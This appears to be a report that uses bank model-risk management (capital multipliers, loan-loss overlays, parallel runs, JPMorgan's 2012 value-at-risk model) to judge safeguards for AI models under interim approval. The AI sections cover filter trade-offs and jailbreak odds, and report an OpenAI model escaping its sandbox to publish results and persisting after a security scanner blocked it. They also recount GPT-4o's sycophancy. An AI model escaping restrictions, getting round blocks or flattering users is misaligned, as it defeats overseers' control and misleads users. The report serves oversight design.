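Under the 1996 rules, seven breaches raised the requirement for a bank with an average value at risk of $10 million from $30 million to $36.5 million. The current multiplier applies to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. If expected shortfall is $10 million, seven breaches raise this part of the requirement from $15 million to $18.3 million. Both increases are about 22%, although the dollar amounts under the two rules are not comparable.

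The 22% is how much larger the estimates should have been. Seven breaches in 250 days is a rate of 2.8%. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed 1.911 standard deviations on 2.8% of days and 2.326 standard deviations on 1% of days. The estimate therefore needs to be 2.326 ÷ 1.911 = 1.217 times as large. Multiplying 1.217 by 3 gives 3.65, and by 1.5 gives 1.83.

Chance limits how much a year of results can show about a model's accuracy. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches, which would raise the bank's capital requirement unnecessarily. A model with three times the proper breach rate has about a 13% chance of four or fewer, so the bank may avoid any increase. Seven breaches are stronger evidence of error, since an accurate model would have seven or more only 1.4% of the time.

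A larger margin is enough only up to a point. Under the current standard, a trading desk with more than 12 such breaches in a year can no longer use its own model to calculate capital.

The multiplier is less useful in a model's first year, because a model with no record gets the same minimum multiplier as one with a good record. An approver who wants to compensate for missing tests could instead start with the highest multiplier and lower it as good results accumulate. The developers would then have a reason to collect the evidence quickly.

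### How banks' overlays have performed

The best recent evidence on overlays comes from loan-loss accounting. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 requires banks to set aside money for expected losses before loans default. Their models are trained on past defaults and often miss new risks, such as an energy shortage or a trade war.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, asked 51 banks in November 2022 how they allowed for novel risks, and repeated the exercise with figures for the end of 2023. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports that overlays made up about a quarter of the money set aside for performing loans, with no visible downward trend. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026) reports that overlays at major European banks continued to decline on average at the end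 of 2025. The average does not show whether those banks had improved their models or become more optimistic.

Some banks may also have used overlays to manage their reported earnings, for example by setting aside more when profits were high. The ECB found that banks with higher profits before loan-loss charges tended to have larger overlays, while the amounts calculated by the models showed no such link. It took this as a sign of earnings management. If profitable banks needed larger overlays because they made riskier loans, the models' figures should have risen with profits too. The person who sets an overlay should therefore have no personal stake in the profits it affects.

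A third of the banks lacked a sound process for handling information and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Some used one umbrella overlay for many risks, making it hard to tell which risk the money covers or when to release it.

Another common fault was to add an overlay to total losses without reconsidering which loans had become riskier. IFRS 9 requires a bank to set aside one year's expected losses for a loan in good standing, and expected losses over the loan's whole life once its risk has risen significantly. For a €10,000 loan repayable in full after five years, with a 1% chance of default each year and a 40% loss if it defaults, the bank would set aside €40 under the one-year rule and nearly €200 under the lifetime rule. A 25% overlay on the €40 adds only €10, while reclassifying the loan would add nearly €160. Only 49% of the banks let their overlays affect this classification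 even in part.

Some banks took a shortcut and put the new risks into their general economic forecasts. BusinessLIVE's *Many eurozone banks drag feet on loan-loss provisions, says top ECB official* (2024) reports that Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, objected that trade disruption could threaten exporters while hardly affecting the economy as a whole. Suppose exporters account for 10% of a bank's loans and their default rate rises from 2% to 12%. The default rate for the whole portfolio rises from 2% to 3%, but a model based only on national output will barely change its forecast if output falls slightly.

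Banks with these weak practices also set aside less money relative to their loans. The ECB argues that better information usually raises expected losses, which gives banks an incentive not to look for it. The ECB did not compare overlays with later losses, so its review is evidence of how carefully banks built overlays, but not of whether the amounts were right.

Even so, the ECB considers a well-founded overlay the best option when data is scarce. Forcing a new risk into a statistical model with too little data makes the model worse, and ignoring the risk leads the bank to underestimate losses. Some banks recalculate their borrowers' finances under higher interest rates and estimate how many more would default, which the ECB considers good practice. A bank with an unvalidated model could do the same before it has any defaults to study.

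### When caution is not conservative

In the 2011 US guidance, the OCC called informed conservatism an effective tool but warned that a choice that looks conservative may not be. One example it gave was picking an extreme point from a wrongly estimated distribution. The Basel multiplier has this weakness because its 22% increase assumes normally distributed gains and losses. If large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, the increase is too small. Under Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a widely used alternative, seven breaches would call for an increase of about 40%.

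A margin for error can be wrong in direction as well as size. A low valuation is cautious for a bond the bank owns, but if the bank has borrowed the bond and sold it, planning to buy it back later, a low valuation understates what the bank owes. A rule that marks every bond down by 4% would make the first position look worse and the second look better.

An overlay can also go out of date. The OCC noted that initially conservative assumptions may not stay conservative, and told banks to define and measure the conservatism they claim. In some cases, a bank can measure it by testing the model under severe conditions. A bank that added two percentage points to the model's output when unemployment was 4% should check whether that is still enough at 8%.

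The OCC also warned that banks can use a margin as a substitute for improving the model. Staff may feel less urgency to fix a fault that an overlay already covers, and the ECB's review suggests that some banks benefit from leaving things as they are. In Britain, Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025) reports that banks were still working through multi-year plans to improve or replace models with longstanding limitations. The regulator also wanted them to question whether their adjustments covered everything they should.

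The OCC also pointed out that too much caution leads people to discount the output. If loan officers know that the bank has raised every default estimate by half, they may mentally cut each one by a third, which cancels the overlay exactly.

The 2026 guidance from the OCC and other agencies mentions overlays as one response to a model that no longer performs as expected, but it does not repeat the warnings about conservatism. The reasons for those warnings still apply, and an approver can use them as a checklist.

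### Stricter filters

An AI developer can make a model's output more cautious without changing the model. The most direct way is to use a stricter filter. A filter is usually a separate program that scores how likely each request or answer is to be harmful, and blocks any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful content, but also more harmless content.

Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At the normal threshold, the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. At the stricter threshold, it catches 97% and wrongly blocks 1%.

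| Result per million requests | Normal threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 97 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 8% | 1% |

The stricter threshold stops seven more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,300 for each harmful request stopped. It is worth using if one harmful answer does more damage than 1,300 wrongful refusals, which is easy to believe when the answer gives instructions for a biological weapon but not when it is a rude joke.

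The developer can block fewer harmless requests by using the stricter threshold only where tests are missing. Suppose all 100 harmful requests fall within one untested subject, which accounts for 20,000 of the million requests. With the stricter threshold for that subject and the normal one elsewhere, the filter still misses only three harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 1,200 harmless ones instead of 10,000. This reduction depends on recognising the subject correctly, even when users disguise it.

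Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt were 3%, that figure would still be 46%. A stricter filter gives the developer more opportunities to notice a persistent attacker, but it does not prevent the attacker from eventually getting through.

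A lower threshold works only if the filter gives harmful requests higher scores than ordinary ones. If a new disguise makes a request for malicious code look like homework, the filter may give it one of its lowest scores, and no practical threshold will catch it. A developer that hasn't tested the filter against new disguises doesn't know whether the 97% applies to them. Relying on a lower threshold anyway is the mistake the OCC described, choosing an extreme point on a distribution that is itself wrong.

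### Delayed answers in the GPT-5.6 preview

A developer can also hold a suspicious answer for a second check instead of blocking it at once. OpenAI did this during the GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity*. The company trained the model to refuse prohibited cyber and biology requests, screened answers while the model was writing them, and could pause high-risk requests until a more capable model had reviewed them. OpenAI had warned that these checks could also block or delay legitimate requests.

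A second check can clear many of the harmless requests that a strict filter flags. In the example above, the stricter filter flags 97 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose a slower and better reviewer clears 95% of the harmless requests and wrongly clears 5% of the harmful ones. The system then misses about eight harmful requests in total and wrongly blocks about 500 harmless ones. Both figures are lower than with the normal threshold alone, although about 10,000 requests have to wait for review.

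It was reasonable to accept false alarms during the preview because a blocked partner could complain directly to OpenAI. But the partners were already trusted, so the preview could provide little evidence about misses. An approver should therefore ask for the false-alarm and miss rates separately.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of both kinds of error. In 2025 it described constitutional classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution.

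Anthropic tested the filters with 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The filters faced a harder test from human attackers in a public challenge in February 2025, when 339 people tried to get answers to questions at eight levels of difficulty. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on nearly any question. Filters that stop all but an average of 4.4% of prepared attacks can therefore still fail completely against the most persistent attacker.

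In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer version that evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation, which makes it harder to hide a harmful request by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

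These measurements are Anthropic's own and cover a narrow set of dangerous subjects, but they suggest that improving the filter works better than making the threshold stricter, which reduces one error by increasing the other. The new version cut wrongful refusals by 87% while still resisting experienced attackers. The OCC warned banks in 2011 about relying on conservative adjustments instead of improving their models, and a developer that relies on a strict threshold for months without improving the filter is doing the same thing.

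### Refusals, disabled tools and older models

A developer can refuse a whole class of requests, such as any request to write code that exploits a security flaw. The filter then only has to detect the subject, which is easier than judging the user's intentions. But this also blocks defenders, and attackers may still get help by splitting the task into pieces that do not look like an exploit.

Disabling a tool also protects against the model's own mistakes. If nobody has tested how an agent behaves when it can make payments, the developer can cut off its access to the payment system and let it prepare payments for a person to send. The developer has to enforce this restriction outside the model, because an untested model may not obey an instruction not to use the tool. The isolation also has to hold, and it failed when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

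The developer can also send risky requests to an older model, as Anthropic did when it sent some of Fable 5's to Claude Opus 4.8. This helps only if the older model has passed the tests the new model is missing or is clearly less capable of the harm. The two models may be close in ability. Irregular, a security laboratory that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, found it only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at real-world offensive security tasks, with the gain mainly on longer and more complex ones. Sending a short hacking request to GPT-5.5 instead might have reduced the danger very little.

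The ratings below are judgements about how well each measure compensates for missing tests.

| Measure | What has to work | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter threshold | The filter must score harmful requests above ordinary ones | Moderate against familiar misuse, low against new disguises |
| Refusing a whole class of requests | The system must recognise the subject | Moderate to high against misuse, at a high cost to legitimate users |
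| Disabling a tool | The developer must enforce the limit outside the model | High against harm that needs the tool, none against harm from text alone |
| Fallback to an older model | The system must spot the risky request, and the older model must be safer | Moderate, or low if the two models have similar abilities |

### Which direction is safe

The safe direction for a margin is easiest to define for a bank's capital. A bank that holds $36.5 million against trading losses can survive every loss that a bank with $30 million can survive, and some larger ones. The extra capital has a cost, because the bank may lend less or earn a lower return. The bank can also measure both the cost and the benefit in money.

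It is less clear which direction is safe when an overlay affects decisions about people. A higher estimate of default risk protects a bank from bad loans and may spare some borrowers a debt they could not afford, but it also leads the bank to reject borrowers who would have repaid. The bank's managers can call the higher estimate conservative because they are mainly counting the bank's own losses.

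Adding a margin for error is harder with a general-purpose AI model because the same caution can protect one user and harm another. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous doses of a painkiller may stop both someone who plans to poison a relative and a parent whose child has just swallowed the tablets. Refusing to explain a software flaw hinders both the attacker who wants to use it and the engineer who has to repair it. Even stopping can be unsafe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave doctors unable to find them in either place.

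The two errors also harm different people. A user who is wrongly refused usually knows it and can complain, but someone hurt by a harmful answer may never learn that a model was involved. A developer that listens only to complaints will tend to loosen its filters, and one that fears a public scandal will tend to tighten them, regardless of which error does more damage.

An approver should therefore define the safe direction separately for each use, and state how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to stop one harmful answer. For help with biological weapons, the number may be very large. For questions about poisoning emergencies, a refusal or a wrong answer could lead to a death, so a stricter threshold only replaces one serious error with another. The developer should finish the tests for this use first, or direct these users straight to an emergency service.

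## Reviewing the model more closely while it is in use

A bank chooses its caps, boundaries and overlays before a model goes live, using what it knows at the time. Heightened review is more frequent monitoring, comparison or human checking than a validated model would receive, and it lets the bank act on what it learns afterwards. In the formula for expected harm, heightened review reduces the share of failures not caught.

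### What a bank can check

More frequent monitoring helps only with things that can change between one check and the next. If a supplier starts reporting income in a different format, a weekly data check may find the fault within days, while a quarterly check could miss it for three months. The mix of applicants and the approval rate can also change within a week.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects developers to outline these checks while building the model. The model's owners, users or developers may do the monitoring, but someone independent should review their reports.

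A bank can also compare the new model with an alternative, such as a retired model. The alternative is often called a challenger or benchmark model. Suppose a new scorecard and the old one give different decisions on 100 of 1,000 applications. The new one is wrong on 30 applications, including 20 of those 100. A credit officer who reads the 100 disputed files can find up to 20 errors, compared with about three in 100 files chosen at random. The officer should still read some of the other 900 files, because they contain ten errors that both scorecards made.

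The strictest check is for an officer to read every file before the bank makes a decision. At ten minutes a file, one officer can read 48 in an eight-hour day, so a bank with 500 applications a day would need 11 officers. Officers should decide a sample of cases before they see the score, so that they don't rely on the scorecard.

Officers will sometimes override the scorecard, and the bank should later check whether they were right to. Suppose they accept 100 applicants for whom the scorecard predicted a 15% default rate, and only five default. If the prediction were correct, the chance of five or fewer defaults would be below one in 500. Either the scorecard overestimates the risk of such applicants, or the officers noticed something it leaves out.

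A low override rate is harder to interpret, because the scorecard may be accurate or the officers may have stopped reading the files. It would help to check how long the officers spend on each file and whether they catch errors that the validators plant.

### Running the old and new models together

In a parallel run, a bank feeds the same cases to its old and new models. It can base its decisions on the new model and use the old one as a check, or keep relying on the old model while it studies the new one. An approver should ask whether the second arrangement would be enough, because it may make early use of the new model unnecessary.

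US regulators required a parallel run before large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. During the run, a bank had to show for at least four consecutive calendar quarters that its systems met the required standards, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014). Eight banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, had finished the run by 21 February 2014 and could use their models from the second quarter of that year.

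The announcement gives no start dates, so it does not show how long the runs took. The limit is about six years, because the framework took effect in April 2008. The required minimum was four quarters, but the runs may have taken much longer.

Even after approval, the banks had to meet minimum capital ratios under both the new method and the general rules. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones, are $100 billion under the general rules and $80 billion under its own models, so its capital ratio is 10% under the general rules and 12.5% under its models. Because the bank must meet both minimums, an optimistic model cannot lower its required capital below the level set by the general rules. A bank that uses an unvalidated model could keep its old model as a floor in the same way.

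Parallel runs can also expose faults in the rules. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC clarified parts of the capital framework because of what they saw when reviewing these runs.

A one-year run is long enough to find broken data feeds and calculation errors, but it provides little evidence about defaults, because most twelve-month forecasts made during the run will extend past its end. If the economy was healthy throughout, the run will not show how the model performs in a recession. For new lending, the run also excludes applicants the old model rejected.

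An AI developer can do something similar by sending copies of real requests to a new model while users receive the old model's answers. This works well for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user responds to the old model, so the new model's second answer no longer fits. Agents are harder still to test this way, because an agent with real tools can do damage even when nobody reads its answers. The developer would have to give it simulated tools.

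### Why early loan results can mislead

Banks commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late. If the first payment is due a month after the loan is made, even a borrower who never pays will not be counted as in default for about four months. A bank that checks defaults every week will therefore see none in about the first 17 reports, however poor the loans are.

The results can still mislead after a year. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans at the start of each month. The model predicts that 4% will default within a year, but the true rate is 8%. In each month's group, no loans default in the first four months, and 1% of the original loans default in each of the next eight. After 12 months, the bank has made 12,000 loans and seen 360 defaults, which is 3%. A manager who compares this with the 4% forecast will conclude that the model overestimates defaults, although the true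 rate is twice the forecast.

The 3% is low because many of the loans are too new to have defaulted. The bank can avoid the mistake by grouping loans by the month it made them. The first month's 1,000 loans have 80 defaults instead of the predicted 40.

If the bank knows from older loans how defaults build up with age, it can find the error sooner. After six months, the model's forecast implies 15 defaults among the loans made so far, but 30 have defaulted. The chance of at least 30 defaults would be below one in 1,000 if the forecast were right and defaults were independent. By then, however, the bank has used the faulty model to make 6,000 loans, which it cannot take back.

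### Watching requests, accounts and agents

AI developers can see many failures much faster than banks can, but what they see depends on what they monitor.

| What the developer monitors | What it can detect | When it can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests and answers | Plainly harmful content, broken output | Before the user receives the answer |
| Accounts over time | Repeated misuse, sudden changes in volume, links between accounts | After a pattern appears, which may take days |
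| An agent's sequence of actions | Steps that together break an instruction or security limit | During the task, if the monitor can pause it |

A bank's loan decision usually takes effect after hours or days, which gives an officer time to read the file. An agent may take hundreds of actions in that time. If 200 agents each take 500 actions per day, and a person spends ten seconds approving each action, the developer needs about 35 people. If only irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, need approval, and these are 1% of the total, two people can spend almost a minute on each.

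The developer therefore has to leave most of the checking to software. A monitor that checks each action separately can approve every step of a task even when nobody would have approved the overall result. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026.

### The long-horizon model OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, and the model then behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

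In one case, staff asked an AI model to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Earlier models stopped when they could not reach GitHub, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and submitted the results publicly.

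OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The leaked information was a harmless training improvement, but closing the submission would have been just as late if the leak had contained a password or a customer's data.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a security scanner blocked it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.

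Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

The replay is useful evidence, but OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat the original behaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. An approver should grade such an event by the damage it could have done, since the next command may not time out.

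The monitor also lets the user resume a paused session after examining it. Suppose staff run 1,000 sessions a day, five of which break a rule, and the monitor pauses four of those five and 2% of the others, or about 20. Five in six pauses are false alarms, and a user who wants the work finished may get used to pressing "continue". For an unvalidated model, someone with no stake in the task should review at least a sample of the decisions to resume.

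The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that repeatedly patching the latest problem leaves a "time bomb". OpenAI answers that better results on tests derived from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use. Both points can be true, because those tests can improve behaviour generally, but they start from failures that somebody noticed, and a model may have others that nobody has noticed.

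The monitor also has to cover every place where the model runs. OpenAI published its account on the same day that it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, which happened during separate cybersecurity tests. The absence of serious incidents in one internal use was no evidence about the other. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise says that risk depends partly on whether a company's monitors reach all its deployments and how the company responds to what they find.

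OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning during long sessions and training runs, using a system that checks the reasoning continuously as it is written and escalates concerns. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that this takes about 20% more computing during development. An increase that large gives a developer a reason to cut back on monitoring as soon as a model seems safe.

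### An update that users liked

Close monitoring is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

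According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests before launch, which used prepared questions, generally gave favourable results. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

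The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test with users judged the result by the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training encourages it and the test counts it as an improvement, however large the sample. A bank would make a similar mistake if it trained a scorecard to agree with its loan officers and then judged the scorecard by how rarely they overrode it.

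OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, even though the fault was visible to ordinary users and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model.

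OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. It also promised to publish known limitations with smaller updates.

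It is better to test a vague doubt about a model than to block the release over it, because blocking on every such doubt would stop many good releases. If three experienced testers dislike a model's tone, for example, the approver can delay the release for a few days, ask them to collect the answers that bother them, and have other people compare these with the old model's answers without knowing which model wrote which.

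### Allowing for missed failures and slow responses

The earlier rollout example assumed that reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch only a share d of failures, the 95% upper bound after n requests with none detected becomes:

upper bound on failure rate = 3 / (n × d)

After three million requests, a review that catches half of failures bounds the failure rate at 2 in a million instead of 1 in a million. The table shows how this affects the next stage of the rollout, at 10 million requests a day.

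| Share of failures caught | Bound after 3 million requests | Failures a day the bound allows at 10 million requests | Days at 100,000 requests to reach a bound of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a million | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 2 in a million | 20 | 60 |
| 10% | 10 in a million | 100 | 300 |

The developer also has to estimate the share of failures that reviewers catch, for example by planting known failures. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted failures, the 95% range for the true share is about 40% to 60%. A cautious developer would use 40%, which raises the bound to 2.5 in a million.

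An average detection rate can hide a type of failure that reviewers never catch. Reviewers who catch half of all planted failures may be catching nearly all the broken code and none of the bad medical advice. In that case, three million requests without a detected failure put no upper limit on the rate of bad medical advice. The GPT-4o tests were similarly unable to detect sycophancy, and running more of the same tests would not have helped.

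Once a failure is visible, further harm depends on how quickly the developer stops it and how heavily the model is used. Suppose one request in 10,000 fails and the developer takes five days to stop the failures. With usage capped at 100,000 requests a day, 50 requests would fail in that time. At a full scale of 100 million requests a day, 50,000 would fail. Cutting the response to one day at full scale would still allow 10,000 failures, 200 times as many as under the cap with the five-day response. Closer review is therefore a poor reason to remove a usage cap early.

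The five days include the time to notice the fault, decide what to do and withdraw the model. A developer can decide faster by choosing beforehand which results will require withdrawal, and can withdraw the model faster by practising a return to the old version. It can notice the fault sooner only by measuring something that the fault affects.

The following ratings are judgements about how well each form of review compensates for missing tests.

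| Form of review | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|
| More frequent monitoring | High for faults that appear quickly, such as bad data, and low for loan defaults |
| Comparison with another model | Moderate, but low for errors the models share |
| Human check before each decision takes effect | Moderate to high at low volume, low if reviewers have seconds per case |
| Parallel run in which the old model decides | High for technical faults, low for outcomes that take years or that the old model prevents |
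| Automated monitor that can pause an agent | Moderate to high for familiar failures, unknown for new ones |
| Monitor that only reports afterwards | Low for harm that nobody can reverse |

### Who does the reviewing

A developer's staff may have reasons to interpret ambiguous results favourably, and outsiders usually see too little to correct them. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company.

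ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access, based on each project's needs, to some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

The assignments differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

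*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

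OpenAI may also ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The public will therefore learn least about models that have not yet been released. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the foundation's board, will receive the full report.

Critics objected that this fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's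 internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to speak to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from the promise. He has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach and knew how such work is done. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but noted that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

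OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The reply is reasonable for a first trial, and protecting trade secrets is legitimate. But the restrictions especially hinder finding the faults that matter most here, those nobody has thought to test for, because an assessor who has to request specific records and people must already suspect where the problem lies. British bank supervisors expect validators to have enough standing to challenge developers, and access to the board when they need to raise a concern. Transluce can similarly go to the Safety and Security Committee, but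 it has less freedom than bank validators to look around.

The assessors can still improve early use if they test OpenAI's monitors against failures the company did not choose, and if the approver sees the results before allowing wider access. Their published terms do not include a power to pause a model, so finding a fault can limit the harm only if someone with the authority to stop it acts in time.

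## Time limits, conditions for wider release and their enforcement

The interim approval document permits use before validation is complete and sets when that permission ends. It should also name the person who can stop the model and the results that require that person to act.

### What an interim approval must state

The table shows six items that an interim approval needs, with invented examples.

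| Item | Bank scorecard for small firms | AI model in limited preview |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tests | Comparison of forecasts with a year of actual defaults | Outside evaluation of tasks that last more than a day |
| Deadline | 30 June next year | Six weeks after the preview opens |
| Controls | $20 million of lending a month, no loan above $200,000 | 20 customers, 100,000 requests a day, no payment tools |
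| Who checks the controls | A named validator, monthly | A named engineer outside the product team, daily |
| Withdrawal trigger | 15 or more missed first payments per 1,000 loans | Any confirmed action outside the permitted systems |
| If the deadline passes | The loan system returns to the old scorecard | The preview stops accepting requests |

Approvers can easily leave out the last item. If the approval doesn't specify what happens after 30 June, the scorecard stays in use until somebody decides to stop it, and there may be nobody who wants to. If the approval lapses on that date, the people who want the scorecard have to produce the missing results. The bank also needs a working fallback, or its managers will renew the approval regardless of the test results.

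A lower numerical trigger catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Suppose the scorecard implies that 1% of borrowers will miss their first payment, and the true rate is 2%. A trigger of 15 missed payments per 1,000 loans would catch this error about 90% of the time, but it would also go off about 8% of the time if the scorecard were right. Raising the trigger to 18 cuts false alarms to between 1% and 2%, but catches the error only about 70% of the time. While validation is incomplete, the lower trigger is usually better, because a false alarm only returns the bank to its old scorecard for a few weeks.

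### Who may grant an exception

The 2011 US guidance linked the authority to grant temporary exceptions with other controls, such as "timelines for completing validation work and limits on model use". It did not describe an authority to approve early use with neither a deadline nor a limit. The agencies have since rescinded that text, so a US bank that wants to keep this link has to write it into its own policy.

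Such a policy can also require more senior approval for longer periods of early use. The head of validation might approve the first three months, the bank's risk committee a further three, and the board anything longer. The same system would suit an AI developer, but the head of the product should not be one of the approvers, because that person is usually responsible for the launch date.

A deadline and a list of tasks are still not enough if nobody checks them, as JPMorgan Chase found in 2012.

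### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its traders in London also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a large collection of credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts). The bank limited the office's value at risk, in this case the loss that the office was expected to exceed on about one trading day in 20.

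The fullest accounts are the 130-page report that a task force of the bank's managers published in January 2013 and the 300-page report that the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published that March. The task force was examining its members' own employer, but its findings about the model are harsh, and the subcommittee's are similar.

In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and its positions pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January. The office was counting on a new value-at-risk model, which its staff expected to show a lower figure, to get back under the limits without reducing its positions. The bank's Model Review Group, which validated models, approved the new model on 30 January.

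The task force found some evidence that the group had rushed its review because of pressure from the office, and that this may have made it more willing to overlook problems. The expiry date on the limit unintentionally gave the office a reason to get the model approved by the end of the month, while no one had a comparable reason to finish the tests.

Several tests were incomplete at approval:

- **Back-testing.** The group accepted a comparison with profits and losses on some of the trading days in a two-month period. The model's developer said that the office lacked the data for more, since each day's calculation needed records of positions for the previous 264 trading days.
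- **Comparison with the old model.** The group did not compare the two models' results. It reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated, so its figures should be more accurate.
- **The working calculation.** The group concentrated on the method and on test results that the office supplied. It knew that staff were copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and described the process as error-prone.

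The approval included an action plan requiring the office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the Model Review Group had no basis for believing that the office could do this in the time allowed, and neither the group nor the office's own risk managers checked whether it had done so. The office never automated the calculation. The model's developer, who reported to the trading side of the business, ran the spreadsheets and often changed their formulas.

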